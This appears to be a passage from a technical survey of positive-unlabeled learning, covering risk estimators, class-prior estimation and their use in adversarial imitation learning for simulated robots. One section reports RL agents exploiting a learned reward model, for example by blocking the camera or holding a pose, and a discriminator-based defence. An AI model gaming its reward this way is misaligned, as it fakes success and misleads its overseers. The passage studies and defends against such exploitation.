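### Dividing the scores by a constant

*PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries* (Denis, 1998) showed that learning from positives requires extra information about the underlying distribution, and defined a formal model in which unlabelled examples supply some of it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled examples* (Denis, Letouzey and Gilleron) later presented an algorithm that relied on a guess of what fraction of all examples were positive. This fraction, the class prior η, is still the hardest quantity to obtain.

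Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found that a classifier trained in the naive way is still useful. Suppose that every positive has the same chance c of receiving a label. An ordinary classifier learns to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, and g(x) is its estimate of the probability that x has a label. Only positives receive labels, so g(x) is the probability that x is positive multiplied by c, and therefore

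probability that x is positive = g(x) / c

If doctors have diagnosed a fifth of all diabetics, c is 0.2, so a person with g(x) = 0.1 has a 0.1/0.2 = 50% chance of having diabetes. Dividing g(x) by c keeps the scores in the same order and only moves the threshold on g(x) for calling someone positive from 0.5 to 0.5c.

A similar conversion exists for a discriminator trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and agent samples. If the agent's successes look like the demonstrations, the probability that an agent sample is a success is α·D/(1 − D). At α = 0.5, an ideal discriminator scores a success at 0.67, which the formula converts to 1. For an ideal discriminator, PU learning would therefore only change the scale of the scores, so any further benefit must come from its effect on discriminators that are far from ideal.

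### Measuring false positives without any negatives

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, corrected the training loss instead of the finished scores. For any group of samples, let R0 be the average loss if every sample in the group has the label "negative", and R1 the average loss if every sample has the label "positive". With fully labelled data, the classifier's expected loss, or risk, would be

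R = η·R1(positives) + (1 − η)·R0(negatives)

Nobody has identified the negatives, so the second term looks impossible to calculate. But the unlabelled data are a mixture with a fraction η of positives, which means that

R0(unlabelled) = η·R0(positives) + (1 − η)·R0(negatives)

Moving one term to the other side gives the identity on which most later methods depend:

(1 − η)·R0(negatives) = R0(unlabelled) − η·R0(positives)

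The right-hand side contains no negatives. Substituting it into the risk gives

R = η·R1(positives) + R0(unlabelled) − η·R0(positives)

The first term penalises missed positives. The second treats every unlabelled sample as a negative, as GAIL does with agent samples. The third subtracts the part of the second term that comes from positives in the unlabelled data.

Suppose η = 0.3 and the loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. R0 is then the share of a group that the classifier flags as positive. Suppose also that it flags 90% of diagnosed patients and 34% of untested people. Out of 1,000 untested people, it flags 340. About 300 of the 1,000 have diabetes, and the classifier should flag 90% of those, or 270, so the other 70 people it flags must be false alarms. False positives therefore contribute 0.34 − 0.27 = 0.07 to the risk. Healthy people make up 0.7 of the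 group, so the false positive rate is 0.07/0.7, or 10%. Missed diabetics contribute 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, for a total risk of 0.10. The hospital now knows how many false alarms there are, but not which people they are.

Du Plessis and colleagues simplified the risk to 2η·R1(positives) + R0(unlabelled) − η, which ordinary software can minimise by giving the positives extra weight. In the example this is 0.06 + 0.34 − 0.3, again 0.10. Training needs a smoother loss than zero-one, but the simplified formula is only valid if the losses for the two labels always add up to 1. The popular hinge loss doesn't meet this condition, and it adds an unwanted penalty that grows with η. When du Plessis and colleagues separated handwritten 0s from 7s with η = 0.9, a classifier trained with the hinge loss labelled every image positive and got 9.9% wrong. One trained with the ramp loss, which meets the condition,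 got 1.8% wrong.

The ramp loss is not convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) also removed the bias, but by using different loss functions for the positives and the unlabelled samples. This method was as accurate as the earlier one and needed much less computation. The full three-term formula is valid for any loss, including the cross-entropy that GAIL uses.

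### When the estimated risk falls below zero

This estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a true risk. Suppose a large network memorises the diagnosed patients, so that it flags all of them and none of the untested people. The first two terms are then zero and the third is −0.3, so the estimated risk is −0.3. A perfect classifier would score 0, so minimising the estimate favours the network that memorises. If that network also flags no new patients, it misses every diabetic among them and its true risk is 0.3.

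The correction fails because it assumes that the classifier flags known and hidden positives at the same rate. The problem is worse with cross-entropy because the loss has no upper limit. If the network scores every known positive at 0.9999, the third term is about −2.8, and it keeps falling as the scores approach 1.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, started from the fact that the last two terms together estimate the loss on negatives, which can't be below zero. Their estimator clamps that part:

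R = η·R1(positives) + max{0, R0(unlabelled) − η·R0(positives)}

The memorising network now scores 0 instead of −0.3. That only ties it with a perfect classifier, so the training procedure also pushes back against memorisation. It works on small batches:

1. Calculate r = R0(unlabelled) − η·R0(positives) on the batch.
2. If r is at least −β, take an ordinary step that lowers the full, unclamped risk.
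3. If r is below −β, take a step that raises r. A separate setting can make this step smaller.

The slack β makes the procedure tolerate some chance variation between batches. If the classifier is perfect but a batch of 100 untested people happens to include 25 diabetics instead of 30, then r = 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05. With β = 0, the procedure would take a corrective step on this batch and on nearly half of all such batches. With β = 0.1, it would ignore most of them, but it would also leave some real overfitting uncorrected. At the largest permitted β, the corrective step never happens, and the method is the same as the unclamped one. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 for the non-negative estimator throughout, so their experiments don't show how to choose it.

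In the first test, the classifier had to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. With a linear model, the clamp made no difference. With a neural network, the unclamped risk went negative on the training data and the network's error on new images rose. The network trained with the clamp finished with the lowest test risk, below that of a network trained on 100 labelled positives and 50 labelled negatives.

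Kiryo and colleagues then trained deeper networks on four datasets of digits, news articles, photographs and numerical features, with 1,000 labelled positives each. The unclamped method overfitted on all four and the clamped one did not. The clamped method also beat ordinary training with labelled negatives on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth, but the tests favoured it. Ordinary training had only about 250 to 560 negatives, a number they took from earlier theory about when PU learning can do better, and they gave the clamped method the true η.

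Clamping makes the estimate too high on average, because it can raise the estimate but never lower it. Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow, as long as the classifier's average loss on negatives stays above zero. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) calls clamping ad hoc and replaces it with a function intended to correct the estimate more gently.

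### Which positives receive a label

The formula measures R0(positives) on the known positives and applies the result to the hidden ones. This works only if the known positives are a random draw from all positives, which Elkan and Noto called the "selected completely at random" assumption. The assumption is doubtful for medical records because, as Bekker and Davis note, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are and on socioeconomic status.

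Selection bias can give a bad classifier a lower estimated risk than a perfect one. Suppose that 30% of untested people have diabetes, half of them severely and half mildly, and that doctors have only diagnosed severe cases. A classifier that flags only severe cases catches every known positive and flags 15% of the untested group, so its estimated risk is 0 + 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. A perfect classifier flags 30% of the group, for an estimated risk of 0 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. The unclamped formula therefore ranks the classifier that misses half of the diabetics above the perfect one, while the clamped formula ranks them equally. If η is set to 0.15, the share of severe cases, the formula counts every mild case flagged as a false alarm. Demonstrations have the same bias when experts favour one way of completing a task.

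If the hospital knows how likely each kind of positive is to receive a label, it can correct for this by weighting. Suppose there are 150 severe cases and 150 mild ones, and doctors diagnose 80% of the severe cases (120) and 20% of the mild ones (30). Weights of 1/0.8 and 1/0.2 bring both groups back to 150. Weighting can't help if doctors never diagnose mild cases. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026), which uses labelling probabilities, rules this out by assuming that almost every positive has some chance of receiving a label.

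The labelling probabilities are usually unknown. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either estimate them or make overly restrictive assumptions. One such assumption, described by Bekker and Davis, is that positives are less likely to be labelled the more they resemble negatives. The naive classifier then still ranks examples correctly, so only the threshold is unknown. Many diseases probably fit this pattern, because cases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. But income can also affect who gets a diagnosis, and may be unrelated to how clear the symptoms are.

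### Why the data do not determine the class prior

The formula also needs η, and no amount of positive and unlabelled data can determine it without a further assumption. Suppose that 30% of the untested group have diabetes. The group's records would look exactly the same if 10% had diabetes and another 20% had a different disease with identical symptoms. Garg and colleagues give the general argument. If p, n and q are the distributions of positives, negatives and unlabelled data, then q = ηp + (1 − η)n. For any smaller value η′, the same q also equals η′p + (1 − η′)n′, where

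n′ = [(η − η′)p + (1 − η)n] / (1 − η′)

The new "negatives" n′ include the leftover positives. With η = 0.3 and η′ = 0.1, they are two parts diabetics to seven parts healthy people.

The data can rule out values of η that are too large. For example, η = 0.6 would imply more people with typical diabetic symptoms than the group contains. The largest value consistent with the data is the minimum of q(x)/p(x) over all x. This equals the true η only if no share of the negatives is distributed exactly like the positives, a condition called irreducibility.

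Elkan and Noto knew that η cannot be identified when the positives and the unlabelled data come from separate collections, as demonstrations and agent samples do. They believed that a single collection with some of its positives labelled avoids the problem. Bekker and Davis disagree, because a small number of labels can mean either that positives are rare or that few of them were labelled.

The disagreement is over how Elkan and Noto estimate c. They average g(x) over known positives, which is correct only if no negative could have the same record as any of them. Kiryo and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. Some diabetics have records that a healthy person could also have, and these pull the average below c. Elkan and Noto then estimate η by dividing the share of labelled examples by this average, so the result is too high. In their simulation, with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives,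 the estimate of c was 0.193 and the true value was 0.2, so the error can be small.

A weaker assumption is that some region contains only positives, such as a blood sugar level that only diabetics reach. The threshold method that Garg and colleagues use to estimate the fraction of positives depends on such a region. If negatives also score above the threshold c, the method returns

η + (1 − η) × (share of negatives above c) / (share of positives above c)

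If η = 0.3, and 5% of negatives and 50% of positives are above the threshold, the estimate is 0.37. A higher threshold may exclude the remaining negatives, but it leaves fewer samples to count, so the estimate is noisier. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this method to estimate a class prior.

In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) write that most existing estimators assume irreducibility or something stricter, and that these assumptions can fail and are generally difficult to verify. They instead assume that two features are unrelated among the negatives. For example, two test results might be unrelated among healthy people, while diabetes raises both. The results are then correlated in the unlabelled group, because it contains both healthy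 people and diabetics. The method subtracts different shares of positives from the unlabelled data until the correlation in the remainder disappears, and uses that share as the estimate of η. Hirose and colleagues report better estimates than existing methods give, and they provide a statistical test of the assumption. The method still requires two suitable features, which are probably harder to find in camera images than in medical tests.

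An estimate of η can also go out of date. For example, a hospital might apply its classifier in a district where diabetes is more common. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) proposes an estimator for a new population whose η may differ from the original one. In reinforcement learning, η changes throughout training as the agent improves. Many new PU methods leave the estimation of η to a separate estimator. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026), for example, assumes that η is known and suggests estimating it if it isn't.

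### How well current methods do

*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 algorithms under the same conditions on two image and two tabular datasets. No algorithm was best in every case, and some of the early ones did well.

Wang and colleagues also found a mistake in how many papers had tested the early methods. To create PU data, researchers often take one labelled dataset, keep the labels of some positives and hide all the other labels. If 30 of 100 examples are positive and half of those keep their labels, the unlabelled set has 15 positives among 85 examples, or about 18%, but the risk formula assumes 30%. They fixed this by adding the labelled positives back to the unlabelled set when calculating R0(unlabelled). Demonstrations and agent samples don't need this fix, because they come from separate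 sources.

The table gives percentage accuracy on new images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNette each contain photographs in ten categories, which Wang and colleagues divided into positives and negatives in more than one way.

| Method | CIFAR-10, first division | CIFAR-10, second division | ImageNette, first division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclamped | 80.2 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
| Unclamped, with the fix | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
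| Non-negative | 82.0 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Non-negative, with the fix | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 |
| Best result of any algorithm | 87.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |

With the fix, the non-negative estimator from 2017 was within about two points of the best result in each column. The fix also removed most of its advantage over the unclamped method, which seems to conflict with the severe overfitting that Kiryo and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues saved the network at several points in training and kept the version that did best on validation data, which could be one from before the overfitting began. The fix also discourages memorisation, because the known positives now appear among the unlabelled samples too, and a network that flags only the known positives is penalised for flagging them there.

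Choosing the best version normally requires labelled negatives, and Wang and colleagues criticise earlier papers for using them. The identity offers an alternative, since

accuracy = 2η × (share of known positives flagged) + (share of unlabelled samples not flagged) − η

For the diabetes classifier, this gives 0.54 + 0.66 − 0.30 = 0.90, which agrees with its risk of 0.10. When Wang and colleagues chose settings this way instead of using true labels, most algorithms lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on the first division of CIFAR-10. The exception was Holistic-PU, which fell from 81.8% to 50.2%, no better than guessing. A published accuracy can therefore depend heavily on labels that a real user wouldn't have.

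*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can classify a new dataset without further training. The model is a small transformer, a type of neural network, trained on many synthetic PU problems with different class priors. It takes the known positives and the unlabelled samples together and returns the probability that each unlabelled sample is positive. On 20 tasks built from tabular datasets, its average accuracy was higher than that of four standard methods.

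The user doesn't have to supply η, but the identifiability problem remains. When two values of η fit the data equally well, the network's output depends on which kinds of problem were common in its synthetic training data. The labelled positives in those problems were also chosen at random, so the network wasn't trained to handle selection bias.

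## Treating the agent's samples as unlabelled

GAIL labels every agent sample as a failure, and AGILE discards the samples most likely to be successes. Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning (PURL), which Xu and Denil proposed in 2019, keeps every agent sample and treats it as unlabelled. It assumes only that a fraction η of these samples are successes, and corrects the discriminator's loss accordingly.

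### From "expert or agent?" to "success or failure?"

GAIL's discriminator learns to tell the expert from the agent, whereas Xu and Denil want one that tells success from failure. If someone labelled the agent's attempts, the failures could serve as negatives and the successes could join the demonstrations as positives. Otherwise, the demonstrations are the known positives and the agent's samples are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

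PURL needs a value for η, which GAIL doesn't, and it also relies on the agent's successes looking like a random draw from the demonstrations. Xu and Denil's claim that treating the agent's samples as unlabelled requires no additional assumptions is therefore too strong.

"Success" also only loosely describes what is learned, because the discriminator classifies single camera images instead of whole episodes. Every image in a demonstration counts as a positive, including the first ones, taken before the robot moves. An agent that always fails produces those opening images as often as the expert does but never produces the final ones, so no single value of η describes this mixture exactly.

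### One round of PURL

The algorithm trains the discriminator with the non-negative procedure from the previous section, where R1 and R0 are now the averages of −log D and −log(1 − D).

1. The system draws a batch of images from the demonstrations and a batch of the agent's steps from the replay buffer.
2. The discriminator scores both batches, and the system calculates r = R0(agent) − η·R0(demonstrations), which estimates the loss on the agent's failures.
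3. If r is at least −β, the discriminator takes an ordinary step that lowers η·R1(demonstrations) + r. Otherwise it takes the corrective step, which raises r by pushing scores up on the agent's samples and down on the demonstrations.
4. Each of the agent's steps earns −log(1 − D), where D is the score of the image that follows the action. The policy then trains on these rewards.

Xu and Denil call this version nn-PUGAIL, where "nn" stands for "non-negative", and they call the version without the corrective step PUGAIL. They set β to 0 in all their imitation experiments.

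The conference version of the paper is the one to implement from, because it corrects two problems in the 2019 version. That version states the loss correctly in Equation 10, but Equation 11, which rewrites the loss in terms of log D, appears to swap the expert and agent averages in the clamped part. The 2019 version also writes GAIL's objective in Ho and Ermon's direction, with D high for the agent, but uses −log(1 − D) as the reward.

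### Why the corrective step matters

Without the corrective step, the PU loss does little about irrelevant differences between the demonstrations and the agent's samples. Let p and q be the frequencies of a sample among demonstrations and agent samples, as before. Setting the derivative of the unclamped loss to zero gives an ideal score of

D* = ηp / q

with a maximum of 1. When η equals the success share α, this is the rescaled GAIL score from the previous section, so a success that looks just like the demonstrations scores 1 throughout training.

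But the PU loss does not help in the earlier example, where 90% of the demonstration pictures are brightly lit and 10% of the agent's are. At α = 0.8, it gives a dimly lit success a score of 0.8 × 0.1/0.72, or 0.11, while GAIL gives the same picture 0.12.

The corrective step prevents such a complete separation. Suppose the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations and outputs 0.99 for each of them and 0.01 for every agent sample. With η = 0.5, r is 0.01 − 0.5 × 4.61, or about −2.3, so training has to raise r back to near zero, which in effect requires giving a certain share of the agent's samples high scores.

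The quota doesn't determine which samples get high scores. If the demonstrations stay at 0.99, r is zero both when half of the agent's samples score 0.99 and the rest score 0, and when every agent sample scores 0.9. The loss is the same, but only the first case gives a useful reward. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the choice depends on the classifier's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it learns most readily. Images of a lifted object probably have more in common with the demonstrations than images of an idle arm do, which would favour the right samples.

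The corrective step also raises the scores of samples more strongly when they already score well. The derivative of −log(1 − D) with respect to the network's raw output is D, so a sample scored 0.5 is pushed up 50 times as strongly as one scored 0.01. This could help an exploit, but ordinary steps push the same samples down in the same proportion, so high-scoring failures are still corrected, whereas AGILE exempts them.

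### Lifting and stacking from camera images

Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks: moving a two-legged walker forward, lifting a banana with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one with a robot arm. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received positions and velocities directly, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the reward. A policy trained on the true reward provided 50 demonstrations for walking, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking.

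Each method was run five times. GAIL had two versions, one without augmentation and one that randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the images and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. PUGAIL and nn-PUGAIL also used augmented images.

All the methods came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, GAIL without augmentation overfitted from the start and its policy did not learn. GAIL with augmentation did learn, but nn-PUGAIL learned much faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, the discriminator in GAIL with augmentation began to overfit after 10 million steps. nn-PUGAIL did not reach the best possible performance, but its peak was well above GAIL's.

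The 2019 version of the paper compares the methods "at convergence" on lifting and says that changing the labels largely eliminates GAIL's overfitting. The conference version compares peak performance and adds that nn-PUGAIL tends to level off and eventually decline on both arm tasks. Xu and Denil suspect that the theory for fixed datasets doesn't fully apply to data that change as the agent learns. On these tasks, PURL seems to delay the degradation rather than prevent it, so anyone who wants the policy from its peak also needs a way to measure success.

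nn-PUGAIL had an advantage in these comparisons, because Xu and Denil searched for a good η on each task. They used 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. GAIL has no corresponding setting.

### Unseen demonstrations and unfamiliar blocks

Throughout training on the lifting task, Xu and Denil also measured the share of images that the discriminator classified as successes in four sets: the training demonstrations, held-out demonstrations, held-out failures, and the agent's own samples.

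GAIL's discriminator always accepted the demonstrations it had trained on, but it accepted fewer and fewer of the unseen ones, a sign of memorisation. nn-PUGAIL's discriminator accepted all the demonstrations, seen and unseen. Both discriminators rejected nearly all the unseen failures, so nn-PUGAIL's was not accepting everything. However, the failures were a fixed set, so this does not show how nn-PUGAIL's discriminator would treat an exploit the policy discovered during training.

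As the policy improved, nn-PUGAIL classified more of the agent's samples as successes, and the share settled near η, which was 0.5. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the loss pushes the share towards η whether or not η is correct, and the paper doesn't report the true share.

Xu and Denil also gave the discriminator a reliable spurious feature. The other objects on the tray were cubes in the demonstrations, but longer blocks measuring 4 by 4 by 8 centimetres in the agent's version of the lifting task. A discriminator could therefore separate the two sources perfectly by the shape of these objects, regardless of whether the arm had lifted anything. nn-PUGAIL still did better than GAIL. Since the unclamped loss allows perfect separation, the corrective step is the most likely reason.

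### Switching off an unreliable reward model

A reward model trained on ratings instead of demonstrations can, like other fixed reward models, wrongly reward states that its training data did not cover. The same loss can protect against this error.

Xu and Denil trained a discriminator, D, to recognise states where the reward predictions are reliable. The rated states are its known positives, and the agent's own states are unlabelled because some resemble the rated ones and some don't. The agent receives the predicted reward if D's output exceeds one half and zero otherwise. The predictions must never be negative, because replacing a negative prediction with zero would raise the reward.

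The ratings in the experiments came from the simulator's true reward, on trajectories that another policy had produced at different stages of its training. Without the discriminator, agents found several ways to exploit the reward model:

- The walker held a walking pose without moving.
- On the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana but kept its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high.
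- On the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

With the discriminator, the reward fell to zero once the walker stopped moving or the gripper left the camera image. On lifting, agents with the non-negative version did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On stacking, agents with the non-negative version reached the best possible performance, while agents whose discriminator treated all their own states as negatives levelled off and then got worse.

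Xu and Denil also tried taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, a common defence against exploitation. On the walker, this helped at first, but the policy soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states it reached.

The lifting results also support the argument about the corrective step. The PU version without that step performed about as well as the unprotected reward model, so replacing the negative labels with the basic PU loss was not enough.

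With this defence, the discriminator may also switch off the reward in states that differ from the rated ones because the agent has found a better way to do the task.

### Learning a reward from a fixed collection

A constant η, like AGILE's constant ρ, is easier to justify when the unlabelled samples come from a fixed set of recordings, because α does not change and the policy cannot add exploits to the discriminator's training data.

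*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied the PU loss in this setting. Its method, Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), trains a reward model on demonstrations and unlabelled recordings, uses the model to assign a reward to every recorded step, and then trains a policy on the recordings without running it in the environment. The policy copies a recorded action only when the action's estimated long-term reward is higher than that of the policy's own choice.

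A fixed collection makes memorisation easier because the reward model sees the same unlabelled images repeatedly. If it memorises them as negatives, it gives them no reward, even if they are successes. ORIL therefore trains the reward model on half of the unlabelled recordings, while the policy trains on all of them. ORIL also augments the reward model's images.

The main test used four tasks with a simulated robot arm, each with 8,000 recorded episodes. Żołna and colleagues used between 161 and 298 successful episodes as demonstrations and left the rest unlabelled. The table gives average returns over three runs. Each episode has 400 steps and earns 1 for every step in which the task is solved. The "flat" reward is 1 for every demonstration step and 0 for everything else, as a reward model that had fully memorised its training data would output. The "regularised" column uses an ordinary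 loss with augmentation and the half-split. The next two columns add either TRAIL's constraint on opening frames or the PU loss.

| Task | Best behavioural cloning | Flat | Regularised | With TRAIL's constraint | With PU loss | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 180 | 302 | 303 | 295 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 146 | 100 | 241 | 266 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 58 | 173 | 224 | 214 | 312 |
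| Stack banana | 210 | 208 | 232 | 178 | 257 | 300 |
| Average | 179 | 167 | 237 | 241 | 259 | 310 |

This is the clearest available measurement of what the PU loss contributes by itself. Replacing the flat reward with a regularised reward model raised the average by 70, and the PU loss added another 22, about 30% of the remaining gap to the true reward. On the box task, the PU loss made no clear difference, and even the flat reward worked well. TRAIL's constraint scored slightly higher than the PU loss on two tasks but much lower on stacking the banana.

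ORIL's loss has no clamp, so the clamp is not always necessary. Augmentation and the half-split may have prevented enough memorisation to make the clamp redundant, but the experiments did not test this.

Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 on every task, although they say that roughly 25% of episodes were successful. But they also chose each success as a demonstration with a probability of 1/16 and got 161 to 298 demonstrations, which suggests that about 32% to 60% of episodes were successful. The reward model scores single images, and the share of positive images can differ from the share of successful episodes.

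They also compared ORIL with behavioural cloning on nine other tasks, where the data were joint positions and velocities and most tasks had fewer than ten demonstrations. ORIL did better on five, about the same on three and worse on one. On four of the tasks, they then doubled the collection by adding poor recordings. ORIL's return rose by 10% on one task, barely changed on another and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The return of behavioural cloning on all the data fell by 20% to 37%. They kept η at 0.5 although the share of successes had dropped. But the policy also trained on the poor recordings, so the drops in ORIL's return can't be attributed to η.

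Later work has often applied the PU loss to existing data. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) trains a PU discriminator on expert demonstrations and recordings of mixed quality, and turns its scores into rewards for those recordings. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) applies the idea to skills, which are short sequences of actions, instead of single steps. It learns which skills are useful from a few expert demonstrations and many that are easier to collect, then uses those skills to speed up reinforcement learning on new tasks.

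The labelled examples can also be bad ones. *UNIQ* (2024) adapts an earlier method, discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning, to learn from undesirable demonstrations, and uses it as a baseline. The discriminator treats these demonstrations as the labelled class and a mixed collection as unlabelled. The policy then copies each action in the collection with weight 1/d − 1, where d is the discriminator's score. An action with d = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.11 and one with d = 0.1 gets a weight of 9, so actions that resemble the bad examples have little influence on the policy. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), which relabels robots' own recordings, cites discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning and another method that adds PU learning to behavioural cloning.

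### When the demonstrations are the mixture

PURL trusts every demonstration, but people make mistakes and some recorded attempts may be poor. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reverse the roles. Their method, UID, treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the agent's samples as the known class. It assumes that a fraction m of the demonstrations resemble what the agent currently does, and trains the discriminator on

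max{0, R1(demonstrations) − m·R1(agent)} + m·R0(agent)

This is PURL's loss with the two sources swapped. The subtraction removes the part of the demonstrations that the agent already matches. Early in training, the agent performs poorly and resembles the worst demonstrations, so the remaining positives are mostly good demonstrations. As the agent improves, the subtracted part changes, and so does the agent's target.

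The tests used three simulated walking and running tasks. A quarter of the demonstrations came from a well-trained policy and the rest from three worse ones, which were either earlier checkpoints or noisy versions of that policy. UID scored higher than GAIL on every task with both kinds of poor demonstration, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of the six comparisons. It also did best of five methods on a simulated task of fitting nuts onto pegs, where only three of the ten human demonstrations were good. UID worked across a range of values for m, and 0.7 was usually the best.

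According to the theory, training ends with a policy that matches all the demonstrations, including the bad ones. The experiments were consistent with this, as UID's discriminator classified the good demonstrations less accurately as training went on. Wang and colleagues interpret this decline as the method gradually including more of the data. A user who wants only the best behaviour might therefore have to stop training early.

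The paper also tested a version of GAIL that treats the agent's samples as unlabelled, as PURL does. With imperfect demonstrations, it did about as well as ordinary GAIL and sometimes worse. This is unsurprising because the PU loss corrects the labels of the agent's samples but still treats every demonstration as a success.

### The PU loss against other forms of regularisation

PURL's experiments cannot fully separate the effect of the PU loss from that of augmentation. On lifting, GAIL learned only with augmentation, and adding the PU loss improved it further. But Xu and Denil did not run nn-PUGAIL without augmentation, so it is unclear whether the PU loss would have worked by itself.

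Orsini and colleagues ran the broadest independent test, which included the PUGAIL loss among seven ways of regularising the discriminator and covered five movement tasks and five tasks with a robot hand. The discriminators received joint positions and similar measurements instead of images, and each agent had 11 demonstrations.

Spectral normalisation did best overall. It rescales each layer of the network so that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in ordinary classification, came close. On the four easiest tasks, no regulariser helped much.

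The PU loss was more sensitive than most of the others to the discriminator's learning rate. It did best at a rate of 10⁻⁶, the lowest in the main experiment and 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suggest that such slow learning is itself a form of regularisation. Tuning the rate therefore narrowed the gap to the other methods. In the final comparison, with tuned settings and 30 runs per method, the PU loss beat spectral normalisation only on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail.

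Those two tasks resemble Xu and Denil's test with the changed blocks. The demonstrators could stop when they considered the task finished, but the agent always had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly. The PU loss may be most useful when the two sources differ in a way that the agent cannot change, because it prevents the discriminator from rejecting all the agent's samples. This pattern is plausible, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

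The unclamped loss did much better on the robot-hand tasks, while the clamped loss did better on the movement tasks. Xu and Denil's finding that only the clamped loss helped with lifting may therefore be specific to large networks trained on images, which can memorise more easily.

Image generation gives more favourable evidence. In *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) treated generated images as unlabelled, reasoning that some become as realistic as photographs. They added the non-negative PU loss to four kinds of generative adversarial network and tested each on five datasets. The standard image-quality score, on which lower is better, improved in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. With the original type of network, it fell from 46.1 to 16.9 on pictures of cats but only from 48.4 to 43.9 on faces. With a network that already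 penalised steep changes in the discriminator's output, the score on faces fell only from 36.1 to 35.7.

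## What happens when the assumed success share is wrong

PURL fixes the class prior η before training, although the true success share α changes as the agent learns. Xu and Denil write that η should increase as the policy improves, but leave a changing value to future work. If α rises from near 0 to near 1, a constant η of 0.5 is too high until α reaches 0.5 and too low after that.

### When η is too low

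Without the clamp, PURL's ideal score is ηp/q, up to a maximum of 1, where p and q are a sample's frequencies among demonstrations and agent samples. Guo and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for generated images. On a success that looks just like the demonstrations, q = αp, so

D* = η / α

whenever η is no larger than α. Xu and Denil do not derive this. The numbers in the tables and worked examples below follow from the loss functions and do not come from experiments.

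| Success share α | GAIL, 1/(1 + α) | PURL, η = 0.5 | PURL, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With η = 0.5, PURL scores successes much higher than GAIL does at α = 0.5, but this advantage disappears by α = 1. If the agent's samples at α = 1 follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, PURL's unclamped loss is half of GAIL's for every discriminator. Both methods then have the same optimal discriminator, so any remaining benefit must come from the clamp.

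Assuming a lower success share η can make PURL worse than GAIL. PURL gives successes a lower score than GAIL does whenever η is less than α/(1 + α), where α is the true share of successes in the agent's samples. This threshold is 0.33 at α = 0.5 and 0.5 at α = 1. With η = 0.25, PURL scores successes lower once they make up more than a third of the agent's samples.

Training can still work when successes score low, because failures that look nothing like a demonstration still score zero. At D = 0.25, PURL's reward of −log(1 − D) is 0.29, whereas AGILE's threshold would give no reward. But the discriminator's errors matter more as the gap between the scores of successes and failures shrinks.

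### Why the average score equals η

The ideal discriminator's average score over the agent's samples is the sum of q × ηp/q, which is η. This holds at any level of agent skill, as long as q is at least ηp for every kind of sample. If the agent does something so much less often than the demonstrators that q is below ηp, the score for it is capped at 1 and the average falls below η.

On lifting, the share of the agent's samples that nn-PUGAIL accepted settled near η = 0.5, which Xu and Denil describe as correctly approximating the class prior. But the formula predicts an average score of 0.5 even if the true share was 0.8 or 1. The true share may well have been higher than 0.5, because the policy was close to the expert by then and PURL counts every demonstration image as a positive. Older samples in the replay buffer would have lowered the true share somewhat.

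The share of images scoring above one half would be better evidence. At α = 0.8, an ideal discriminator scores every success 0.63, so that share would be 80%. But if the discriminator scores nearly every image close to 0 or 1, the share and the average score are almost the same, and both are close to η.

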